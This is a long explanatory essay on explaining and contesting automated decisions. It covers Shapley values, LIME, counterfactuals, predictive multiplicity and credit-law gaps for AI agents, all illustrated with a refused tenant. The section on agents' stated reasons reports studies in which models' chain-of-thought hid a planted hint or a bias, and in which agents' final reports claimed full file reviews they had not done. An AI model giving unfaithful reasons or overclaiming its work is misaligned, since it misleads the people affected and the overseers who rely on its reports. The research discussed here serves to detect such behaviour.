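Feature attribution methods divide a model's result among its inputs, called features. They calculate each feature's contribution from the model's outputs, so they don't rely on a language model to describe its own reasons.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to the tenant, the method starts from the average score and adds her details one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected score. The change can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature *i* is

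φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The term f(S) is the expected score given only the features in S. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that, among methods that add up feature contributions, only this formula meets three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's result, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more.

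When a score adds up points and the features vary independently, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. Using the table's averages for all applicants, the eviction contributes −13.5, the debts −12 and the job +3. These add up to −22.5, the difference between the average score of 73.5 and the tenant's 51. The two negative figures match her shortfalls in the reason-code calculation, so for a simple score like this one, a reason code reflects the same calculation as a Shapley value but leaves out the number.

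More complicated models need the full formula. If the agent deducted another 10 points from anyone with both an eviction and a debt in arrears, the method would split that penalty between the two. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that works only near a particular case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For the tenant, it would work as follows:

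1. Create many variations of her file, for example with no evictions or three debts.
2. Run each one through the model and record the result.
3. Give more weight to variations that resemble her real file. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from her file and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a simple formula, with only a few features, that best reproduces the weighted results.

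The simple formula is the explanation. Here it would subtract about 15 points per eviction and 8 per debt. It would add slightly less than 3 points per year because some variations would exceed the five-year limit.

LIME is good at exposing models that have learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the model.

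The tenant's problem is different because the model that scored her works as its designers intended. It deducts 15 points for an eviction in her file, even if the eviction was a stranger's. LIME and Shapley values can both describe that deduction accurately, but neither shows whether the eviction belongs in her file.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different to reverse the decision. Software usually finds one by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the result. For the tenant, it would look for the smallest change to her file that brings her score to at least 60.

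| Change to her file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One more year in her job | 54 | Refused |
| One debt cleared | 59 | Refused |
| One debt cleared and one more year in her job | 62 | Accepted |
| No eviction | 66 | Accepted |
| Both debts cleared | 67 | Accepted |

Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change. If each eviction, debt or year counts as one step, removing the eviction is the smallest change that works, and the tenant would learn what she needs to know from the explanation. But designers mostly build these tools for recourse, so they exclude anything a person can't change, such as a past eviction. The quickest remaining advice is to clear both debts.

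That advice is accurate, and following it would get her accepted next time with 67 points. But she would have paid off two debts to get a flat she already qualified for. The stranger's eviction would remain on file and could count against her the next time a landlord's agent found it.

Huang and Grote argue that recourse and contestation tend to need different counterfactuals. Recourse needs counterfactuals about things a person can change, while a discrimination claim usually involves things they can't, such as race or age. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so a company can choose the least embarrassing one. It could tell a rejected job applicant that he would have got an interview with another year of experience, without mentioning that he would also have got one if he were white.

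The number of possibilities to check grows quickly because a decision may change only when several characteristics change together. In one example, a model would still have rejected an applicant if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have accepted her as a white man. Someone testing ten such characteristics, each with one alternative, would have to check 1,023 combinations.

For wrong records, Huang and Grote recommend simply showing the person the record and asking whether it is correct. In their example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that figure. People can overlook mistakes in their own files, so showing them the record does not guarantee that every error will come to light, as Huang and Grote claim it does. But the tenant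 would spot the false fact immediately, because the agent used only three facts about her.

### Why an odd explanation doesn't prove the decision wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal account of what it means for a decision to be wrong. The letting company wants to know whether the tenant would pay her rent, which it can't observe in advance. Let *y* be 1 if she would pay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with her features *x* would pay, and let *τ* be the probability an applicant must exceed for the company to accept them. Freiesleben and colleagues define two ways in which a decision can be open to challenge:

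- It is *normatively contestable* if it doesn't match *y*, for example because the company refused someone who would have paid.
- It is *epistemically contestable* if it doesn't match what *p(x)* and *τ* require, for example because the company refused someone whose true features made her a good enough risk.

The company has only a model's estimate of the probability that the tenant would pay, based on recorded features that may be wrong. It doesn't know the true probability, *p(x)*, or whether she would actually pay, *y*. Recourse helps her become someone who would pay, while contestation lets her argue that she already was when the company made its decision.

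Both definitions use the company's own aims as the standard, so they don't cover a tenant who thinks landlords shouldn't consider evictions at all, or one who claims that an accurate model discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, but Huang and Grote examine discrimination as their first case. In their view, showing that the decision would have changed if only the person's race were different may be enough to demand a review.

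People often hope to contest a decision by showing that its explanation makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Their model rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower. An explanation generated with LIME also indicated that a larger request improved the applicant's chances.

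Something is clearly wrong with that model, but the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying, and its model doubles the true chance of low-scoring applicants. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The first applicant has found an error in the model, but her refusal was correct.

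Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, combined with sound common sense, can show that the model decides some nearby case wrongly. They prove the same for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which nearby decisions almost never change. Their result for LIME is weaker still, because errors in the model's estimates for nearby cases may not change any decision.

The loan example comes from a deliberately overcomplicated model that was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. So the example can't show how often good models behave this strangely, but the logical point applies to them too.

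### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that wrong inputs, overlooked evidence and disagreement between equally good models do justify reversing a decision.

The tenant can prove that one of the inputs was wrong and that correcting it changes the result, raising her score from 51 to 66. Her proof assumes that the model is otherwise right. The company would find it hard to object to that assumption, because it would have to reject the model it uses to choose tenants.

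An error doesn't always change the outcome. If she had three debts in arrears, removing the eviction would only raise her score from 43 to 58. The error would entitle her to a corrected file but not to a new decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to try alternative inputs, and Huang and Grote suggest allowing a limited number of such queries.

"Without the eviction, you would have passed" is a counterfactual. Alone, it describes only the model, but combined with proof that the eviction isn't the applicant's, it shows that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' negative results apply to counterfactuals combined with common sense, so they don't rule out combining one with such proof.

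Overlooked evidence can help a person prove a decision wrong even when all the recorded data is accurate. The bank customer's payment to his builder was unusually large, but he could show the bank a contract and an invoice. Huang and Grote describe a vegan whom a model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He can learn which assumption to challenge from a counterfactual that mentions his diet, provided he knows enough medicine to see why the assumption is wrong.

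Freiesleben and colleagues back this up with a proof that, when predictions are the best possible, using more information does not increase wrong decisions on average. That is true if the cut-off is 50%, but it can fail at other cut-offs. Suppose a landlord accepts only people with a better than 90% chance of paying, and every applicant seems to have a 94% chance. The landlord accepts them all, and 6% of those decisions are wrong. The landlord then learns from new evidence that half the applicants are certain to pay and the other half have an 88% chance. The landlord now refuses the second group, and so wrongly turns away 44% of all applicants.

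A landlord with such a strict cut-off may prefer that result, because they care far more about avoiding a bad tenant than losing a good one. So extra evidence can serve the decision-maker's aims while producing more mistaken refusals. This supports letting people submit evidence in their own favour, but not letting companies collect whatever they like. The company's model also cannot score a builder's invoice, so a person must judge how much the invoice matters.

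### When equally good models disagree

Suppose the company could have used a milder formula that takes off 10 points per eviction and 6 per debt. The tenant would then have scored 70 − 10 − 12 + 12 = 60 and passed, even with the false eviction on file. If both formulas predict equally well, the refusal came from the company's choice of formula, and the company can't claim that the evidence required it.

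Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. According to earlier research summarised in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), it is most pronounced near the cut-off and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

Freiesleben and colleagues use the disagreement between models to calculate a minimum chance of error. Suppose the company builds 100 equally good models, and 30 of them would accept the tenant. Then 70 models are wrong about her if she should be accepted, and 30 are wrong if she should be refused. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

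This doesn't mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If she should be refused, the model that refused her was right, however many others disagreed. The calculation also assumes the data recorded about her is accurate, so she would need to have the eviction removed first. Disagreement between models therefore seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it automatically. A company that accepted everyone its models disagreed about would in effect lower its pass mark.

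In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) recommend treating disagreement among models about a person as a warning that a model may be unreliable for that person. They measure it with the *conflict ratio*, the share of models that disagree with the majority, which is 0 if every model agrees and 0.5 if they split evenly. To estimate it, a company trains many models with different settings and different samples of its data, and keeps those that are about as accurate as the best one.

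In a test on artificial data, half of the cases were impossible to predict. Training 10,000 models on identical data left much of the disagreement undetected. Training just 200 models, each on a different random sample, gave a good estimate of it.

But Frohnapfel and colleagues defined "about as accurate" loosely, as within ten percentage points of the best model. In a test on US census data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, so a model that was right 67.6% of the time could count. A company could reasonably ignore an objection based on a model that much worse than its own. A fair test for the tenant would need a tighter limit, set in advance. The company would also have to choose the models without looking at her file, because otherwise she could search for a model that accepts her and the company could search for models that don't.

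### The trade secrecy and gaming objections

Companies may object that explanations reveal trade secrets. If the letting company allowed people to enter any file and see its score, they could work out the starting score and all three weights with four queries. Repeated queries can also expose sensitive information about people whose data was used to train a model. Huang and Grote accept that companies need to limit queries, though each limit makes it harder to find a useful counterfactual. They suggest providing case workers who know the model and can help people choose what to ask.

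The tenant needs only a list of the facts the agent used about her. That would reveal the false eviction without revealing the formula, and the company could then correct her file and rerun the score itself. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold someone's own data, though it is a better reason to restrict queries.

A stronger reply from Freiesleben and colleagues is that people can't use a right to contest without this evidence, and that a company unable to provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This is persuasive for evidence about inputs, but harder to accept for evidence about model disagreement. Training 200 small scoring models is feasible, but few deployers could retrain a large language model 200 times to answer a complaint.

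SCHUFA, the German credit bureau that once refused to disclose how much each factor counted, has introduced a score that people can work out for themselves. According to SCHUFA, the score adds up points for twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. PwC Legal reports that the old method used about 250 data points, and that someone with no payment problems now automatically gets 264 points.

Publishing the formula hasn't made errors easy to correct. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from Germany's federation of consumer organisations, describes complaints received between March and May 2026. One man wanted to correct SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address. He said SCHUFA didn't tell him where its information came from and would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate. Another asked SCHUFA to review his score and was told only that it was correct.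 The federation chose especially striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

The other objection is that people who understand a score will game it. The German complaints lend this some support, although they don't involve cheating. Some people said they felt forced to consider their score when deciding whether to change providers. Keeping an expensive phone contract to protect a score doesn't make people more likely to pay their bills, so the score becomes a worse guide to who will. Huang and Grote add that privileged people usually find it easier to game a system, which could increase inequality.

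Gaming is mainly a problem for recourse, because recourse tells people how to get a better result next time. The tenant can't game the score by proving that an eviction belongs to someone else. Tenants could falsely deny their evictions, but the company can ask for evidence.

Fraud detection is the hardest case, since criminals would benefit from knowing which payments trigger a freeze. But a bank could tell a customer that it was concerned about his payment to a builder without disclosing the amount that triggered the alert. He could then send the builder's invoice to show that the payment was legitimate.

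## Can an AI agent give an accurate account of why it acted?

An AI agent's account of why it acted is often informative, but it isn't reliable enough to supply the reasons in a notice. The company that runs the agent can get better evidence by repeating the decision with one input changed and checking whether the result changes.

### How an agent differs from a scoring formula

The scoring formula that refused the tenant used three facts and gave the same answer every time. Suppose instead that the letting company's agent runs on a large language model. It reads her application and the company's instructions, searches the web for her name, reads the results and emails her a decision. Its inputs are whole documents, and anything in them might influence the result. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of language models that judged loan applications, found that the loan's ID number influenced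 most decisions on its US data.

The same application can also get different answers. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, the output can vary. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), servers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can affect the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models as judges and found that 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts flipped between repeated runs at temperature zero.

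Agents can also vary in how they look for information. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models. The agents reliably used the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. That variation rarely affected success in those tests, but it could matter to the tenant. A search for her surname could find the stranger's eviction, which a search for her full name and town might miss.

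A language model's explanation of its decision is another output of the model. When it writes that it refused someone because of her rental history, that may or may not be what produced the refusal, whereas a scoring formula's 15-point deduction for an eviction does lower the score.

### Do stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether this text disclosed what had influenced the answer. The researchers put a hint in the question, such as "the answer is C". Models usually gave the suggested answer, although they would often have chosen another without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about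 39%. When they didn't mention the hint, they generally justified the answer as if they had worked it out themselves.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short account might describe most of the reasoning correctly but leave out one influence. That is a fair defence of the model, but such an account doesn't help the tenant if it leaves out the eviction.

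More recent research tests decisions closer to hers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university places. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and compared the decisions across hundreds or thousands of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version, but judged that the applicant's strengths outweighed the same ratio in the other.

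The unmentioned influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, so they changed the outcome for few applicants. Some edited applications may have differed in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the study shows that reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to check for discrimination.

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without its explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

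(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The results ranged from 11% to 37% across models. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model, even a stronger one, so they seem to contain information an outsider can't easily get.

However, for between 5% and 15% of explanations, all five predicting models made wrong predictions. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. If even 5% of a company's refusal letters were misleading, 500 of every 10,000 people it refused would get one.

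Models also differ in how much their answers depend on the reasoning they write. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models. For most general-purpose models, the answer changed less than 18% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks.

Agents can even misreport what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review and compared their final reports with logs of the files they had opened. The agent didn't open every file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. The tasks were software and document reviews, not decisions about people, but a notice stating that an agent considered someone's whole application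 should also be checked against the agent's log.

### People give wrong reasons too

The letting company might reply that its clerks are no better at explaining their decisions. A clerk who refuses a tenant because of a vague dislike may sincerely believe the reason was the tenant's debts, and nobody can observe the clerk's thoughts to check. This is a good argument against requiring agents to understand themselves perfectly, and also a reason not to assume that a human reviewer's stated reasons are accurate.

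The comparison with human clerks is a weaker argument for accepting an agent's reasons without testing them. A clerk can't forget about an eviction and decide the case again 20 times, but a company can rerun an agent without that information. A pattern in one model's decisions can also affect far more people than a pattern in one clerk's. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that a shift of 3 to 5 percentage points would affect tens of thousands of decisions if companies used these models widely. Companies therefore can test an agent's reasons better than a clerk's, and they have more reason to do so.

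### A procedure for producing the notice

Research on why agents fail suggests a way to produce reasons that a company can support with evidence:

1. Keep the action record and the exact model version.
2. Find the step that decided the outcome.
3. Rerun the case from that step many times, with and without the disputed input.
4. Write the reasons from the record and the reruns.
5. Check the text against both before sending it.

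The record has to contain everything the model received, including its instructions, its settings and the text of each web page as it was at the time. The model's name isn't always enough to identify it, because a provider may change the model without renaming it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" to help customers track such changes. The company also needs to keep the version of its policy that applied.

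According to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), the step that carries out a harmful action usually isn't the step that determined it. In the tenant's case, the agent sent the refusal last, but the outcome may have been settled earlier, when it accepted the stranger's eviction as hers. Shah's method returns to each step in turn, lets the agent choose again many times and records how often the bad outcome follows. Repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so harmless early steps can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. If repeating the match between the tenant and the record often leads the agent to accept her application, but repeating the email never does, the match was the deciding step.

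Shah checked this method on artificial cases with known answers, so there is less evidence of how well it works on real agents. A quicker approach is to ask another model to read the log and pick out the mistake. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had 13 models do this for 62 failed runs and replace one action in each. With the best model's corrections, the agent's success rate was 51 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns. But there were five runs that no model could repair, and a repair can work even if it isn't made where the trouble began. A model's diagnosis is therefore a good suggestion of where to test.

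Each rerun should begin from the saved record just before the deciding step. If the agent restarts the whole task, it may behave differently for unrelated reasons, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a suitable method for search agents, deleting one document from the results and replaying everything from that point. The company also has to replace the agent's real tools with simulated ones so that the reruns don't send the tenant 40 more emails.

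*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that a single pair of changed and unchanged reruns can't establish what an action caused, because the difference between them may be due to chance. The unchanged reruns are essential because they show how often the agent would refuse her on the same evidence.

### What the reruns show

Suppose the company runs the tenant's case 40 times. These numbers are invented.

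| | Refused | Accepted | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs with the eviction record | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 20 runs without it | 3 | 17 | 15% |

If the record made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 300,000 tries. The exact rates are less certain because there were so few runs, but their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They are roughly 70% to 97% with the record and 5% to 36% without it.

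The company can also estimate how many refusals depended on the record. At most 3 of the 18 would have happened without it, so at least 15 depended on it. If the measured rates were exact, the minimum share would be

(0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90 = 83%.

This is strong evidence that the eviction was the main reason the agent refused her, though it can't prove that for the original run. It also doesn't show whose eviction it was, which depends on the court record, or whether she would pay her rent. Separately, the two acceptances in the first row show that the agent sometimes accepts her on the same evidence that led it to refuse her, so the original decision was partly luck.

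Forty runs also do not rule out other influences. The company would need a separate test for her name or religion, and an effect as small as the 3.7 points in the loan study would take thousands of runs to detect. Discrimination of that size will show up only in an audit of many applicants.

Removing one input at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the agent found evictions belonging to two strangers and would refuse her for either one. Removing either record alone would still leave about 18 refusals in 20, so the company might conclude that neither mattered. To see their effect, it has to remove both together.

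In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show why accepted tests of explanations can conflict like this. One test removes the factor that the explanation names and checks whether the result changes. Another keeps only that factor and checks whether the result stays the same. An explanation that names only one stranger's eviction would fail the first test and pass the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation is for. The tenant needs to know about both evictions, because correcting only one would not change the result. The official commentary on Regulation B already forbids lenders that use credit scoring from leaving out any principal reason.

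In the simpler case with one eviction, the company could write:

> We refused your application mainly because of an eviction recorded against someone with your name. Our agent found the record on a court website on 3 March. Without it, the agent would probably have accepted you. If the record isn't yours, you can tell us and we will correct it.

The action record supports the second sentence, and the reruns support the first and third.

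### Can a language model write the notice?

Language models can write a notice fluently, but tests of their accuracy have had mixed results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small, older model the four main factors behind a credit assessment and told it whether each had raised or lowered the risk. In the case they audited, the model reversed the direction of three of the four despite careful instructions. They concluded that a company must check the text after the model writes it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a loan refusal written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that completely matched the scoring model's calculations. Newer models probably do better, but two examples are too few to show how often either kind makes mistakes.

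The largest test, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models for refusals made under fixed rules, including US rules on food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

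When a refusal had several reasons, the leading commercial models named enough of them to make a different outcome possible in 92% to 99% of cases, while the smaller open models did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Arunkumar's test was about recourse, but a missing reason also harms people who contest a decision. They may disprove the only reason they were given and then lose because of one the notice left out.

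Asking for every reason helped the weaker models, but in a test of three of them, giving them the complete list of reasons worked best. The company should therefore give the model the findings from the record and the reruns instead of asking it to work out the reasons again.

A second model can help check the draft if the company asks it the right question. Arunkumar's judging models rated 84% to 89% of explanations as correct or nearly so, including many that would have led to another refusal. The best judge separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. For the tenant, the equivalent question is whether she would be accepted if she disproved everything in the notice. The company can answer it by rerunning the case.

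Readers' preferences should not be the main test of a notice. In a mortgage test, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) found that underwriters and prospective consumers preferred a specially trained model's explanations to those of a model without that training for their clarity and the trust they inspired, among other qualities. An explanation can have both qualities and still be false, and someone who receives a clear, convincing notice with the wrong reason may not dispute a decision they could have overturned.

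### When the company can't rerun the case

The model may no longer be available by the time someone complains. OpenAI states that a model stops accepting requests through its standard service once it reaches its shutdown date. The company's *Deprecation notice* set a shutdown date of 23 July 2026 for a March 2025 version of its computer-operating model, about 16 months after that version. The tools around the model can disappear too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled Agent Builder to end on 30 November 2026. A record kept for the three years that Colorado will require could easily outlast the model that produced it.

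Anthropic has promised to preserve all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible in principle to rerun a case later, but it doesn't give a letting company or a tenant access to a retired model. A company that runs a downloadable model can keep its own copy. A company that reruns the case on a newer model learns what that model would decide, which may differ from what the old one decided.

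Changed web pages cause a similar problem. If the court website has since corrected its record of the eviction, an agent that visits it again may accept the tenant, and the company could wrongly conclude that the eviction had never counted against her. The company needs the text that the agent originally read, not just the address of the page.

The safest time to run the tests is soon after the refusal. Testing every refusal would be expensive, but a company could at least test those still in dispute before the model's announced shutdown date. If it misses that date, the company can still list in its notice what the agent read and did, and state that nobody can now test which item caused the refusal. The tenant could still spot the eviction from that list.

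## Where do AI agents break rules written for lenders and databases?

The dispute procedure in credit law requires a decision, a company that made it, a file that someone can correct and enough time to correct it. An AI agent can harm someone even when one or more of these is missing. Extending the law to cover more of agents' actions wouldn't be enough, because the person harmed could still have nothing to dispute or no company to dispute it with.

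### No decision to give notice of

A company's duty to send a notice begins when it turns someone down. Suppose a recruiter's agent searches 5,000 profiles and suggests 20 people. It hasn't turned down the other 4,980, and most of them don't know the job exists. If the agent skipped one woman because it confused her with someone who has a criminal record, it is hard to say when anyone turned her down, and she has no reason to ask.

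More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday*, the case over hiring software. To be included, each must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. In November 2026 Workday told the court that there was no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

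The court hasn't ruled on these arguments. But if Workday is right about the outcomes, an applicant can't tell from a rejection whether AI played any part in it. Only Workday and the employers could have records that show whether it did.

### Wrong facts with nobody to correct them

A credit bureau must delete an item that the furnisher can't verify. If the letting company's agent found the tenant's supposed eviction on a court website, there is no furnisher or bureau for this rule to apply to. The court has nothing to correct either, because it did order the eviction of somebody with her name. The agent made the error when it matched that record to her.

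The letting company can correct its own notes, but that doesn't stop the next landlord's agent from running the same web search and making the same match. She would then have to win the same dispute again. When a credit bureau deletes a false item, by contrast, every lender that later buys a report from that bureau gets the corrected version.

Agents can also copy errors from each other. Many save notes for later tasks, so one agent could wrongly record that the tenant had been evicted, and others could copy this into their own notes. Credit law requires furnishers to send corrections to the other nationwide bureaus, and lets people have a bureau notify recent recipients of a report. Both rules depend on knowing who received the information. An agent's notes may not show which agents have read them, and a summary may leave out where a fact came from. It is unclear how often errors spread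 this way.

### Harm that comes before the deadline

A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, but the tenant loses the flat within a week, and the bank customer's rent payment fails while his account is frozen. No realistic dispute deadline would prevent either harm.

Shi and DiFranzo point out that different actions need different repairs. A company can restore an overwritten file, but a non-refundable ticket may call for compensation. Even a reversal can be incomplete, because restoring the file doesn't retract a message the agent has already sent. They recommend more evidence and independent review before an agent takes actions that are hard to repair. Credit law's protections, by contrast, mostly start after a refusal. The main exception is that employers must show applicants a report before rejecting them because of it.

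### Several firms, or no connection to any of them

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives separate duties to the bureau, the furnisher that supplies its data, and the company that uses the report. Responsibility for an agent's action can be harder to divide. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. It also says that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, but a rejected applicant can't see any of this.

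The companies can agree among themselves who will pay for a mistake, but their contracts don't bind consumers, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit expects responsibility to become much harder to assign when a company chains together agents from several suppliers.

Under credit law, the person a file is about can dispute it, even without a contract with the bureau. A similar right wouldn't cover bystanders such as the bank customer's landlord, because he isn't the subject of the bank's fraud check.

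### An audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited how clearly public documents about agents described what an agent can do and what happens when it goes wrong.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoints before an action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
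| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Checkpoints, validation and recovery each didn't apply to one document.

The low numbers partly reflect strict definitions. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, and asking a model to check its own work didn't automatically count as independent validation. A feedback form counted as a clear way to challenge an action only if the document also described a route to review. Many documents mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when a review took place or which effects someone could undo.

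None of the 46 research papers clearly described a way to challenge an action, perhaps because such papers usually describe a technical contribution. But the 17 other documents followed a similar pattern. Tool use was clear in 11 of them, checkpoints in one and recovery in none.

The audit can't show how many working agents lack these protections, because its sample was chosen for technical detail rather than at random and covered only public descriptions. The counts are better evidence of what developers choose to explain than of what a harmed person can do.

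### The frozen account, stage by stage

The table applies Shi and DiFranzo's seven stages to the invented bank customer and shows whether he could get from the original permission to a remedy. It assumes that his bank's terms resemble Kroo's and that no employee approved the freeze.

| Stage | What it requires | What happened | Does the path hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Someone authorised an action of this scope | The terms let the bank restrict an account it reasonably suspects of misuse | Yes |
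| Action | The step that caused the harm is identifiable | The agent froze the whole account, so the rent payment failed | Yes |
| Trace | A record links the step to its evidence and policy | The bank has a log that the customer can't read | Only for the bank |
| Checkpoint | A person or rule can stop the step in time | The agent froze the account without a pause | No |
| Validation | An independent check uses suitable evidence | Nobody asked to see the builder's invoice | No |
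| Recovery | Someone can reverse or compensate for the effects | The bank lifts the freeze, but the rent is still unpaid | Partly |
| Contestation | The people affected can obtain a review | The customer can complain, but his landlord has no clear route | Partly |

The customer's first problem is that he can't see the trace, but the missing checkpoint harms him most. The bank could have held the payment to the builder, asked him about it and let the rent go through. It may have had reason to go further, since a thief with access to the account could have tried another payment. A useful checkpoint would therefore have to be quick. It might allow regular payments to a known landlord while stopping payments to anyone new.

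After the bank lifts the freeze, the customer still has to notice that the rent failed, send it again and perhaps pay a late fee. The bank could log the case as resolved before he has done any of this.

### When the bank can't give its reasons

Anti-money-laundering law can prevent a bank from explaining its decisions. In the United States, section 5318(g) of title 31 of the U.S. Code bars a bank that has reported a suspicious transaction from telling anyone involved in the transaction about the report. In the UK, section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal a report if doing so is likely to harm an investigation.

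A UK bank that suspects money laundering can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before it moves the money. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally blocks the transaction for another 31 days. During that time, the customer may not be able to find out why his payment hasn't arrived.

The secrecy has a good purpose, because a launderer who knew about a report could move the rest of the money. It doesn't apply to the many fraud freezes that involve no such report, and a bank can ask a customer about an unusual payment before it reports anything. But if banks explained every ordinary freeze and stayed silent only when they had made a report, customers could infer a report from the silence. A cautious bank therefore has a reason to send everyone the same vague letter, including customers to whom it could lawfully explain the freeze.

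An outside reviewer who could see the confidential evidence would solve part of this problem, much as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling lets a regulator or court examine trade secrets. The customer still wouldn't know what to argue against, but the reviewer would have checked the bank's grounds.

### Can a company blame its software?

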